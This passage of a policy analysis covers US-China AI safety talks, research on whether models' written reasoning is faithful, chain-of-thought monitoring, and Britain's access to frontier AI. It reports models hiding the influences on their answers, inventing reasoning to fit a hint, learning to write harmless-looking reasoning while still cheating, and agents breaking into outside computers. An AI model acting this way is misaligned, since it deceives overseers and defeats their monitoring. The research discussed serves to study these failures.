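| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

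Shared infrastructure has the worst ratings because a computing cluster built for safety research can also train a dangerous model. Protocols have the best ratings because they mostly contain what both sides already know.

A protocol for reporting AI incidents shows why. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into the computers of a Chinese port during a test. Under an agreed protocol, an American office might have 12 hours to tell its Chinese counterpart what had happened, which systems the agent had reached and whether it was still running. That message would not help China build a better model, and no Chinese official would need access to the agent. The remaining danger is that each government might press for a definition of "incident" that covered the other's failures better than its own. Bucknall and colleagues note that states and companies often use the writing of standards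 to advance their own interests. They suggest first agreeing on a common definition, then settling which incidents countries should report, to whom and in how much detail.

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities are riskier because a good test shows how to get the most out of a model. Suppose a model completes 20 out of 100 hacking tasks with ordinary instructions, and 60 after the testers find better ones. The higher figure matters more for safety, since attackers will also look for better instructions. But if the testers share their method, a rival may get a similar improvement from its own model. Something similar happened when the instruction to "think step by step" greatly improved models' performance on many tasks and developers then built it into some products. The tasks can also reveal secrets, because a serious test of biological or cyber weapons relies on specialist knowledge. If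 the two sides tested a model together, the rival might also gain access to it.

Some work on evaluations avoids most of these problems, such as testing whether models produce false or biased content, or studying how scores become inflated when test questions leak into the training data. However, the first recommendation in *Promising Topics* was for governments to discuss tests for dangerous capabilities, where the stakes are higher and sharing is harder. A sensible compromise, closer to a protocol than to joint testing, would be for governments to discuss which abilities to test for and what to do when a model has them, while each keeps its questions and methods secret.

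The ratings are judgements, and none of the paper's 22 authors listed a Chinese affiliation. Chinese officials might worry more about American inspectors or tampered software than about helping a rival catch up. Bucknall and colleagues also chose not to estimate the benefits of cooperation in each area. A subject can be safe to discuss because there is little to gain from it, so the ranking alone should not decide an agenda.

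### The Initiative's meetings with Chinese experts

The Initiative's own meetings have mostly dealt with rules and procedures, which by this reasoning are among the safer subjects. In 2024 it held a Track II dialogue with Yale Law School, where representatives of technology companies from the United States, Britain and China discussed how to regulate foundation models (large models that developers adapt for many purposes) and how to put the rules into practice. The companies would have to follow such rules, so they could say which were workable. The Initiative did not name the companies in its review of the year.

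On 25 July 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative helped to run a workshop on AI emergencies in Shanghai, alongside the World AI Conference, with Tsinghua University, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford China Policy Lab. Experts from Britain, the United States and China discussed emerging risks from advanced AI, early warning signs of them, and how countries could respond to a disaster. The Initiative described cross-border coordination on such crises as "broadly lacking". In the same year it brought Chinese, British, European and American legal scholars to Oxford to discuss AI law, copyright and data protection.

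The partners matter because a British university cannot easily bring well-placed Chinese experts together alone. Tsinghua, Concordia AI and Carnegie had already worked with the Initiative on its Paris report, and Kwan Yee Ng, a senior programme manager at Concordia AI, became a research affiliate of the Initiative in early 2025. Both suggest a continuing relationship, which Track II talks need because people speak more freely to those they already know. The Initiative's accounts of the meetings list subjects and partners but no proposals that the participants agreed on, so outsiders cannot easily judge the value of the discussions.

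### The official dialogue of 2026

The two governments announced a new AI dialogue when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would develop best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. The Chinese announcement did not specify the dialogue's scope, as the newsletter AI Safety in China noted. Officials discussed AI again during trade consultations in September, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive.

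Later that month, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and to hold the next exchange in November. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while the Chinese foreign ministry called them the China-US AI Dialogue. Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also wanted to prevent misunderstandings and keep human judgement in control.

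Much of this resembles the work from Oxford. *Promising Topics* had recommended that governments discuss non-state actors and tests for dangerous capabilities, and both the second paper and the Shanghai workshop covered incidents. But these are fairly obvious subjects for two governments that share an interest in preventing terrorism and accidents. After the presidents' agreement of 2023, Tsinghua researchers had suggested the use of AI against crime and terrorism as a fruitful topic, in an article translated by CSIS, *中美人工智能对话可以谈些什么* ("What can a China–US AI dialogue talk about?"). The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 are a simpler explanation for the interest in incidents than a workshop held a year earlier.

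The clearest documented link is in Kimmel's article, written shortly before the September summit while he was a fellow at GovAI. He asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for the official dialogue on how much each would help reduce serious risks and how likely real progress was. Some of the topics came from *Promising Topics*. Seven of the raters were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked on Track II or AI safety.

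The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined value and feasibility, the leading topics were nuclear risk, non-state actors, biosecurity controls on models, and the danger that AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Thirteen people from one diplomat's contacts are a very small sample, but the gap between the groups suggests that people who organise unofficial talks may overestimate what governments can achieve.

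There is also a link through Scott Singer, who co-wrote the second Oxford paper and listed the Initiative as an affiliation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* bases its proposed agenda for official talks partly on a suggestion by Singer and Christina Knight. Both links are to outside advice about the dialogue. They do not show that an American or Chinese official used the research, so this case falls short of adoption.

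### Leaks and empty talk

One objection to such meetings is that they give away secrets. IAPS identifies two dangers, that participants could spread knowledge of how to build AI that is useful for attacks and that they could accidentally reveal what their own side's systems can do. Track II talks may be riskier than official ones in one respect, because an engineer from an AI company knows more technical details than a diplomat and may have less practice at withholding them. The usual response is to choose subjects that do not require such details, which is the purpose of ratings like those of Bucknall and colleagues. Bucknall and colleagues also point out that American and Chinese researchers already write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. A careful meeting about incident reports would add little to the knowledge the two countries already share.

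The other objection is that governments use talks for show. Kimmel, who supports the dialogue, concedes that both governments may want to talk without acting. A dialogue gives them something to announce after a difficult summit, makes them look responsible, and can delay binding rules. Two earlier cases give the critics some support. In 2015 the two governments promised not to hack for trade secrets with the intent of helping their companies, but neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement soon failed. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to use a telephone link meant for such crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

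Kimmel replies that public support from leaders, even if partly symbolic, protects officials who want to do practical work. Brookings would start with a short list of narrowly defined risks that experts can treat as technical problems, and discuss limits on releasing models only after the two sides have built some trust. Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese research centre, warns that new restrictions on each other's AI could undermine the dialogue, and mentions that Alibaba stopped its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database listed a security flaw in it.

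These replies justify trying, but they don't show that the present talks are serious. One practical test is how the governments set up the incident channel. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, said the real questions were whether the text defines an "incident" and who is at each end. Governments that only wanted an announcement could leave both questions open. If they agree on a definition and name the offices responsible, they will have done part of what Bucknall and colleagues recommended, though that wouldn't show that the paper influenced them.

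## Whether a model's written reasoning explains its answers

Tests can show what an AI model does, but regulators and users often want to know why. Many language models now write out their steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a user asks for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model might write that the longest side is the square root of 25 + 144, or 13 cm, and that the three sides add up to 30 cm. Writing out the steps often helps models get more questions right, and the steps read like a pupil's working.

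A model's chain of thought is in ordinary language, so it is easier to read than the calculations inside the model. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "pre-interpreted". If it accurately explains the model's answers, a regulator could use it to check a decision, and a company could use it to find out why a product failed.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that nobody should rely on a model's written reasoning to explain its answers without checking that the steps match what the model did. Fazl Barez, the Initiative's technical director, led the 16 authors, who included Trager and Yoshua Bengio. The Initiative published the paper in July 2025. In a November 2026 revision, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep the main claim but define their terms more carefully and concede more to critics.

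### A right answer with the wrong steps

Under the revised definition, an explanation is faithful if it identifies all the important causes of an answer and correctly describes how they produced it. It need not list every internal calculation. An explanation can be persuasive, and even a good argument, without being faithful.

Suppose a model wrongly calculates the longest side of the triangle as 16 cm. A few lines later, it adds 13 cm to the other two sides and gives the correct perimeter, 30 cm. The written steps would give 5 + 12 + 16 = 33 cm. Iván Arcuschin, one of the paper's authors, had documented such errors with other colleagues. The table applies the revision's four tests to this error.

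| Test | Question | Result for the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Would changing a step change the answer? | Fails, because the 16 had no effect |
| Causal dependence | Does the answer rest on the reasoning given? | May pass, because working out a third side still helped |
| Completeness | Do the steps include every important cause? | Fails, because the correction is missing |
| Soundness | Do the steps follow proper rules of reasoning? | Fails, because the side is 13 cm |

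A careful reader could catch this mistake, since the two lengths contradict each other. In other cases, the text contains no sign of a problem. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the units, carry the one and add the tens. That method does give 95. But the researchers had traced the computation inside the model and found something like a lookup table, including a component for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. The model's account did not include this. Because the model gave that account only when asked how it had reached the answer, the case is better evidence about self-reports than about steps written before an answer.

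The soundness test fits the definition poorly, because a model that reasons badly and writes down that bad reasoning has explained itself faithfully. The revision states that soundness is not strictly required, yet still lists it among four "jointly necessary" properties. The other three tests are enough to show that the triangle explanation is unfaithful, so the argument does not need the soundness test.

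### Influences that models leave out

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant an influence on a model's answer and check whether its explanation mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example multiple-choice questions, reordered so that the correct option was always in the same position. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Their explanations did not mention the position and gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

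Yanda Chen and colleagues later added a hint to the prompt that suggested an answer. Models usually adopted that answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and hinted that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but the researchers found from its internal computation that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value to fit.

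The rates depend heavily on the test. In another experiment, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's specialised training in reasoning. Such training seems to help, but a reader still cannot tell from a single explanation whether it leaves something out.

Barez and colleagues think the cause may be that a model processes information along many routes at once, while a text can describe only one at a time. They cite an experiment in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a calculation of the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. They conclude that the step had little effect. But a model with several routes to an answer may switch to another when it loses the first, so the deleted step may have mattered in the original calculation.

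Most of the evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced several times, and studies have reached different conclusions about whether larger models' explanations are more or less faithful. The evidence shows that a chain of thought can mislead, but not how often this happens with the models on sale at the end of 2026.

### How many researchers rely on the steps

Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers about chain of thought, dated between April 2024 and June 2025, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify them. In the 2025 version, 244 papers presented chain of thought as a way to make their own models or datasets interpretable. These included 16 of the 42 papers on medicine, 17 of the 27 on autonomous vehicles and one of the four on law. The instructions to GPT-4o began with the claim that chain of thought is not interpretable, which may have affected the results.

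The revision covers the same period but uses a stricter test, counting a paper as relying on the written steps only if its method or safety argument would fail if those steps were unfaithful. It found 217 such papers, or 21.7 per cent. The share was 14 of 35 in medicine, 14 of 37 in autonomous robotics, and 3 of 13 in law and finance. The total is lower because the method changed, and does not mean that researchers have become more careful.

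Even 21.7 per cent is probably too high. The authors classified 100 of the papers by hand and disagreed with GPT-4o about ten that it had judged to rely on faithful steps. If the sample resembled the whole collection, GPT-4o would have put about 22 of the 100 in that group, so the true share could be nearer 12 per cent, plus any papers that GPT-4o missed. Most of the ten papers used the steps for a technical purpose, such as a training signal, without claiming that they explained anything.

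That would still be more than a hundred papers, some of them about diagnosing patients. Chain of thought is also common in interpretability research. Of 276 papers with interpretability as a central goal, 20 used chain of thought as their whole method and 81 used it as one component.

### Reading the steps to catch misbehaviour

A model's written reasoning can be useful even if it doesn't fully explain the model's answers. Suppose an AI agent keeps a company's accounts while a second program reads its reasoning. If the agent writes that it will hide a failed payment so that the books balance, the second program can raise an alarm, even if the agent leaves much else out. Bowen Baker and colleagues used this kind of monitoring to catch models cheating on their tasks during training.

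Monitoring should work best on difficult tasks. A model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything, so any steps it does write may not affect its answer. For a long plan, it may have to write down intermediate results to use later, which makes the text part of the computation. This is an important limit on the experiments with planted hints, because a model that already has an answer in its prompt hardly needs to reason.

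In the same month as the Oxford paper, researchers from competing companies, including OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta according to FirstPrinciples, jointly described such monitoring as a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Bengio signed both papers. They are consistent, because written reasoning that sometimes reveals bad intentions can still be a poor account of how a model reached an answer.

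Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied to the Oxford paper in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint, so counting mentions can make models look less faithful than they are. The revised Oxford paper responds that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. That is a good reason for caution in a hospital, but it does not show that the 25 and 39 per cent figures measure faithfulness.

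The two sides are now fairly close. The original recommendations endorsed chain of thought only for communication, but the revised ones also endorse it for monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI companies, makes a similarly limited claim. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) describes the most advanced models as trained to "think out loud" and says this makes them less opaque but does not guarantee that the written steps are accurate.

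Monitoring could also stop working. Baker and colleagues found that when they rewarded a model for steps that looked harmless to the monitor, it learned to write such steps while continuing to misbehave. Developers may also adopt designs in which models reason entirely in their internal state. The AI Security Institute reports that experts disagree about whether these designs will replace current ones, and warns that they would remove one of the strongest current sources of oversight. A regulator that relies on written reasoning therefore also needs to know how the developer trained the model.

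Natural language autoencoders, a newer technique, may not solve the problem. They turn a model's internal state into a description in words, and researchers judge the description by how well they can reconstruct the state from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the technique with chain of thought, which researchers accepted because it led to right answers. In both cases the text can score well without explaining why the model did what it did.

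### Rules that require reasons

In 2025 Barez and colleagues recommended not treating a chain of thought as sufficient evidence of how a model works, testing whether it is faithful, and developing methods that compare it with the computation inside the model. In the revision, they also ask anyone who claims that chain of thought makes a system interpretable to publish the test results with the claim. A regulator could adopt this fairly easily, although the paper does not specify which tests to require or what result would be good enough.

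How much this matters for a rule depends on what the explanation is for. In medicine, a model might copy a diagnosis from a similar case in its training data and then justify it with textbook knowledge. A doctor can still check that justification against the patient's symptoms, so it is useful as an argument. But it would not reveal that the model had relied on something irrelevant, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images.

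In legal decisions the actual cause often matters more, because the person affected may suspect discrimination. Suppose a model advises on 1,000 benefit claims and explains every refusal by the applicant's income. An auditor resubmits the claims with only the postcodes changed, and 80 recommendations change. Postcode influenced the recommendations, although no explanation mentioned it. The auditor needs access to the system to run this test but does not need to understand how it works internally. Rules on such decisions should require tests like this and treat the written reasons as an aid to the person reviewing the case.

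One objection is that people explain themselves no better. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that people often give plausible but inaccurate reasons for their choices, and courts and hospitals accept human explanations anyway. Barez and colleagues reply that other people can check human reasons against documents, that training can teach a model to hide its aims, and that researchers may inspect a model's internals in ways they may not inspect a person's mind. The point about training is the strongest. The point about inspection is more of a hope at present, because the most detailed methods take too many resources to use widely on the largest models.

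The revision also argues that unfaithful reasoning is now a foreseeable risk, which providers must address under the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, for example by warning users. It does not develop this legal argument and leaves questions of liability to later research. In November 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative called the paper "widely discussed" and reported that Barez had been invited to speak at a forum hosted by South Korea's AI safety institute, but it named no regulator or standard that had used the paper. The clearest documented use is by other researchers, including critics such as Zaman and Srivastava, and this does not amount to adoption.

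### Measuring whether AI is under control

In "Flying blind into the AI age" (2026), an article the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists among its news, Maike Osborne and Barez argue that current measuring instruments cannot show whether AI is slipping out of human control. They say better instruments offer a realistic way to rein in both AI and the companies that own it. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Osborne says experts still disagree about AI partly because the evidence is "thin and poorly calibrated".

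Chain of thought is an example of an uncalibrated instrument. If a monitor reads 10,000 chains and finds no sign of bad intent, the models may have had none, or they may not have written it down. If researchers planted 100 cases of misbehaviour and the monitor caught 60, they would know that it misses many, but not whether real misbehaviour is as easy to catch as the planted kind.

Other measurements have similar weaknesses. A review of 445 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, found that many had unclear definitions or weak methods, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated*. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that monitoring after release is much less developed than testing before it. What is being measured also needs a definition, so in *Reframing AI loss of control*,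 Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) ask what it means to have control of AI as well as to lose it.

Osborne and Barez are right about the general trend, but individual failures are easier to establish. When AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026, it was clear without any new instrument that their developers had temporarily lost control of them. It is much harder to tell how common such failures are, or whether a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well elsewhere.

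The European Commission has hired outside specialists to help with this, including METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reports that the specialists will help regulators spot signs that models are evading human oversight. Better tools will restrain companies only where regulators can use them on the companies' models. The Commission can demand access to the models, but the British government still depends on companies to grant it.

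## UK access to frontier AI and a multinational consortium

Britain depends on American companies to let it use frontier models as well as test them. In June 2026 the American government showed that it could end that use quickly. The Commerce Department ordered restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI on 12 June, according to Tech Diplomacy Now's *Frontier AI Access Restrictions Become a Global Policy Issue*. Kerry (2026) identifies the models as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes to export American AI*. Anthropic then needed a licence to supply either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026).

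The order applied according to users' nationality rather than their location, so a British student in California counted as foreign and an American in London did not. According to Hazell's *UK Sovereign AI* (2026), Anthropic could not separate the two groups at short notice, so it switched off both models for every customer worldwide, only days after launching them. The Surrey researchers write that the controls ended on 1 July, 19 days after the order, but the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026) says the American government lifted them only partially.

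Legal commentators noted that no government had used export controls against a live AI service before. Earlier controls applied to goods such as advanced chips. Countries keep any chips they bought before a ban, but people who use a model over the internet lose access when the company withdraws it. The Trump administration later limited OpenAI's latest models to a small group of approved American organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*.

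### The Oxford briefing and its figures

On 6 July, Trager and Amro Awad, who co-direct the Initiative's hardware lab, briefed parliamentarians during Evidence Week, when the charity Sense About Science brings researchers to Westminster. They said Britain could not rely on access to frontier models or on the computing power within its borders. They estimated that Britain hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control of only about 0.1 per cent.

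By these figures, Britain controls 2.5 per cent of the capacity it hosts, or one chip in 40 if all the chips are equally powerful. Both figures are rounded, the smaller one heavily. If the larger is really between 3.5 and 4.5 per cent and the smaller between 0.05 and 0.15 per cent, the share could be anywhere from about 1 to 4 per cent.

The researchers do not appear to have published the analysis behind these numbers. The School's announcement doesn't describe a method or define sovereign control, and the list of international governance papers on the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's website has nothing on the subject. Awad's explanation was that foreign cloud providers overwhelmingly own and operate the machines, which suggests that the researchers looked at both ownership and operation.

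The definition could change the result considerably. Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty* uses the term for infrastructure operated and governed entirely within the country where it is located. A British-owned data centre that relied on an American company's management software would fail that test but pass one based on ownership. A third possible test would count only machines that the state could commandeer in an emergency. ITPro's *Can the UK achieve AI sovereignty?* uses a much broader definition, describing American companies' new data centres in Britain as an expansion of the country's "sovereign compute capability", although many of the chips will be available only to those companies' cloud customers. Under the Oxford researchers' apparent definition, such data centres would raise the 4 per cent figure but not the 0.1 per cent figure.

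The general conclusion does not depend on an exact figure. Amazon and Microsoft have almost 80 per cent of the British cloud market, according to Computer Weekly, although that market covers much more than AI. Earlier Oxford research, described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, had counted the countries where cloud companies keep AI chips, and the briefing added the question of who can turn the chips off.

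### How servers in Britain could stop working

Cloud companies manage their machines through a control plane, the software that determines who may use which machine and for what. Suppose a group of hospitals rents 200 AI chips in a data centre outside London from an American provider. When a hospital wants to analyse scans, it sends a request to the control plane, which checks the hospital's account, finds free machines, issues temporary digital keys and loads the software. The chips outside London then analyse the scans.

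If the American government ordered the provider to stop serving British customers, an employee in the United States could suspend the hospitals' accounts. The chips would still have electricity, but the hospitals could not start new jobs, and jobs already running would end when their keys expired or the provider stopped them. The machines accept instructions only from someone with the provider's credentials, so to take over, engineers in the building would probably have to erase the machines and install a new management system, if the hardware allowed it.

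American export controls, sanctions rules and cloud contracts already allow access to be ended in this way, as the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) pointed out before the Anthropic order. The more familiar worry about American clouds is confidentiality. According to a British cloud company quoted by the House of Lords Library, the CLOUD Act lets American authorities request data that American providers hold abroad. Such requests could expose the hospitals' scans, whereas a suspended account would stop the hospitals from analysing them.

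Control over British servers would not have prevented the loss of Fable 5 in June, because Anthropic had not given its customers the model's weights. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026) raises the same problem with the government's £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan, which could give Britain more computing power but still leave it without a frontier model to run. Trager and Awad therefore recommended that Britain take sovereign control of the computing power needed for critical national functions and develop the next generation of advanced AI with other middle powers, including Canada, France, Japan and South Korea.

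### The multinational blueprint

The Initiative had published the case for joint development on 24 November 2025, more than six months before the American order. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) has 29 authors, including Yoshua Bengio and a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government, but not Trager or Awad. Seven gave the Initiative as an affiliation, and Charles Martinet of the Initiative was the lead drafter.

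The proposal is for "AI bridge powers", countries with plenty of researchers, data and computing power but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Abecassis and colleagues think these countries face a choice between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese models, the supplier can cut off the service, copy sensitive data or hold back the best versions. If they avoid foreign models, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. Open models reduce the dependency, but they lag behind the best closed ones, and new ones might stop being released if governments decide they are too dangerous. A national champion would be expensive for each country and would probably lag too.

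They argue that the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people will use it, so five countries that share a model pay that cost once instead of five times. They project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Split equally among five members, the 2028 cluster would cost each about $4.1 billion. A working programme would also need staff, electricity, repeated training runs and, before long, another cluster.

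These projections could easily be too low. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the underlying data are unreliable, and report that Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, four to nine times their own estimate for that year. They respond that skilful developers can come close to the frontier for much less, as DeepSeek and the French company Mistral have done, but they also criticise national champions for only coming close.

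The briefing's proposal relies mainly on the European Union for computing power. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, which would be a substantial contribution. But Britain is outside the EU, and France is the only EU member among the four partners named in the briefing. Britain would therefore need the EU to share machines meant for the EU's own companies and researchers.

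The blueprint's figures on existing capacity also raise a question about the briefing's estimate for Britain. The data that Abecassis and colleagues use put American computing power in October 2025 at the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that of the other six G7 countries, including Britain, at 79,000 combined. The blueprint also reports that the American total was 75 per cent of the world's, which would give those six countries about 5.5 per cent between them. Less than nine months later, Trager and Awad put Britain's share alone at 4 per cent. British capacity may have grown quickly, or Trager and Awad may have counted it differently, but they have not published their method.

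Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The figure includes people born in Europe who have spent their careers in California. Many leading researchers have a tie to a bridge power, but they may not be willing to move back. That would depend on the salaries, the computing power and whether they believed the project could succeed.

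### Members, money, control and security

Abecassis and colleagues leave the choice of members to the partnership's founding governments. Founders would have full rights, while other countries could join as research partners. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and their rights to use the models would depend on how much they gave. The blueprint gives no total budget, only an estimate that the infrastructure will cost tens of billions of dollars.

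Member states would oversee the partnership, but appointed managers would run it, so that ministers could not delay every decision. It would have a few main sites rather than one per member, because researchers work better in large groups. The founders would also decide whether to license the models to members, run them centrally or release them to everyone. With a licensed copy on its own servers, Britain could keep using a model after a quarrel with its partners. If the partnership ran the model centrally in France, for example, Britain could still be cut off by a foreign country, although it would at least have a vote on the model's use.

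Abecassis and colleagues give security much less attention than it needs. They want the partnership to avoid foreign-owned computing power, because a foreign provider could tamper with a model or cut off access. They also want to protect industrial secrets. But they do not explain how several governments would vet each other's staff, protect model weights at different sites or deal with a member that leaked them. They argue that the best closed models are already dangerous enough to need strong protection against theft. A successful partnership would own such a model too, and would have to protect it across more governments and sites than a single company would.

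### CERN and Airbus as precedents

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a good precedent for sharing costs. Its member states pay in proportion to their means for equipment that none would build alone, and scientists from around the world use it. But CERN publishes its results and does no military work. The AI partnership would keep trade secrets, sell licences and strengthen its members' armed forces, so its members would have much more to disagree about.

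CERN could also take its time. Its member states approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and no rival had built a better collider by the time it started up in 2008. An AI model that took 14 years to develop, or even three, would be obsolete when it was finished.

Airbus is closer in purpose. European governments backed it from 1970 to compete in a market that American companies dominated, and it eventually succeeded, even though it began with American engines. But Airbus did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing in a year until 2003. It could survive that long because airlines keep aircraft for decades and a design slightly worse than Boeing's still sells, whereas AI models go out of date much faster.

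Abecassis and colleagues partly concede this, writing in their notes that the precedents would need significant changes to achieve the necessary speed and that no direct precedent exists for multinational development of frontier AI. The comparisons show that states can share the cost and control of a technical project for decades, but they offer little support for the claim that states could catch up with a fast-moving industry within a few years.

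Satellite navigation may be a better comparison, because countries built their own systems for the same reason. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, who wrote the white paper behind the University of Surrey's announcement, note that Europe funded Galileo partly because the United States might deny it the GPS signal. They use the example to warn the US government that unexplained restrictions lead even allies to build costly duplicates. The example also suggests a more modest aim for a consortium, since Galileo only had to be good enough to use if GPS became unavailable, not far better than GPS.

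### Objections to a consortium

Cost is the most common objection. Woodward and Rogoyski think it is almost impossible for Britain to compete directly with the United States and China, and that a pound spent on basic cyber security for critical infrastructure buys more protection today than one spent on training an advanced model. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* calls full self-sufficiency too expensive and too slow. These objections are strongest against a model built by Britain alone. A consortium would reduce Britain's share of the cost, though several billion pounds would still pay for a lot of basic security.

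Abecassis and colleagues reply that even a partnership that missed the frontier would leave its members with trained people, good datasets and useful infrastructure. But they also argue that only a model competitive with the frontier would free members from dependency and weakness. That standard seems too strict. A hospital that lost access to the best model could manage fairly well with one that was a year behind, as hospitals had done the year before, though a country trying to keep up with foreign armed forces or cyber attackers might not.

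The blueprint projects that the cost of a leading training run will grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, so a partnership that spent two years negotiating its founding treaty would pay almost six times as much for one. Limited electricity could also delay the partnership. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3* reports that power shortages, grid limits and local opposition are restricting new data centres in London. Other members could host the main sites, but Britain would then have less physical control over them.

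A consortium would also add a competitor to the kind of race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled at FHI. Abecassis and colleagues answer that their partnership would have no shareholders and could attract researchers by being more responsible than its rivals, which might then have to improve. This is possible, but governments also face competitive pressure. The blueprint promises them economic growth, military strength and a chance to "even surpass" the frontier, and a government that had paid billions might not accept a long delay for safety tests.

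The objection about American chips is partly right. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in two notes that every strategy they compare requires American chips in practice, and that their plan assumes continued access. The US government could refuse to sell the next generation to a consortium that threatened American companies. But this threat would be slower than the one Britain faced in June, when users of Fable 5 had no warning. Chips already in a European data centre would keep working, and the partnership would have perhaps a year or two to respond before its equipment fell badly behind.

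### Other ways to keep access

Several alternatives would cost less. The table shows whether each could have kept a British service running during the June 2026 shutdown.

| Proposal | Would it have worked in June 2026? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Access guarantee between governments | Only if Washington had kept its promise | The state that gives the guarantee can also break it |
| American frontier model on British-controlled servers | Probably, if the company had already supplied a copy | The company would have to hand over its most valuable secret, probably under an American licence |
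| Open model on British-controlled servers | Yes, with a less capable model | Developers may stop releasing their best models |
| International shareholding in AI companies | No | Shareholders cannot overrule an export order |
| Multinational consortium | Yes, once it had a good model | It would take years and tens of billions of dollars |

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend guarantees between governments because a commercial contract gives no protection when the supplier's own government orders it to stop supplying the service. A guarantee would bind that government, but whether the US government kept it would depend on what Britain could withhold in return. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, countries are likely to seek such leverage from scarce minerals or cheap energy, neither of which Britain has in abundance. A guarantee might still be useful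 if it required notice before access ended, because even 30 days would give hospitals and banks time to switch to another model.

Woodward and Rogoyski also favour running frontier AI locally. Open models make this possible today. Abecassis and colleagues report that some of them are only about three months behind closed models in certain abilities, although a table in their paper puts the general lag at more than six months. Many of the best open models are Chinese. The United States has reportedly considered restricting its own organisations' use of them, and if it persuaded its allies to do the same, the US government would control both Britain's main supply of frontier AI and its fallback.

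In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, FHI founder Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes sharing control through investment instead. Companies would develop the most advanced AI, and people and governments around the world would be encouraged to buy shares in them. Foreign shareholders would receive some of the profits and a say in how the companies behave. The proposal deals better with who benefits from AI than with who can use it during a dispute. Persuading an American developer to move is also unlikely to work. Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, argues that Anthropic would not give up American capital and computing power at a moment it considers decisive.

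The best protection for critical services is probably a combination of the cheaper measures: British-controlled servers, a tested open model that can take over, and a promise of notice from the US government. The Oxford researchers' first recommendation, on computing power, is essential to this and does not depend on the consortium. The consortium is a much larger investment to guard against the possibility that access to the best models will become vital and that the United States will withhold it for years.

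### The Commons committee and the government

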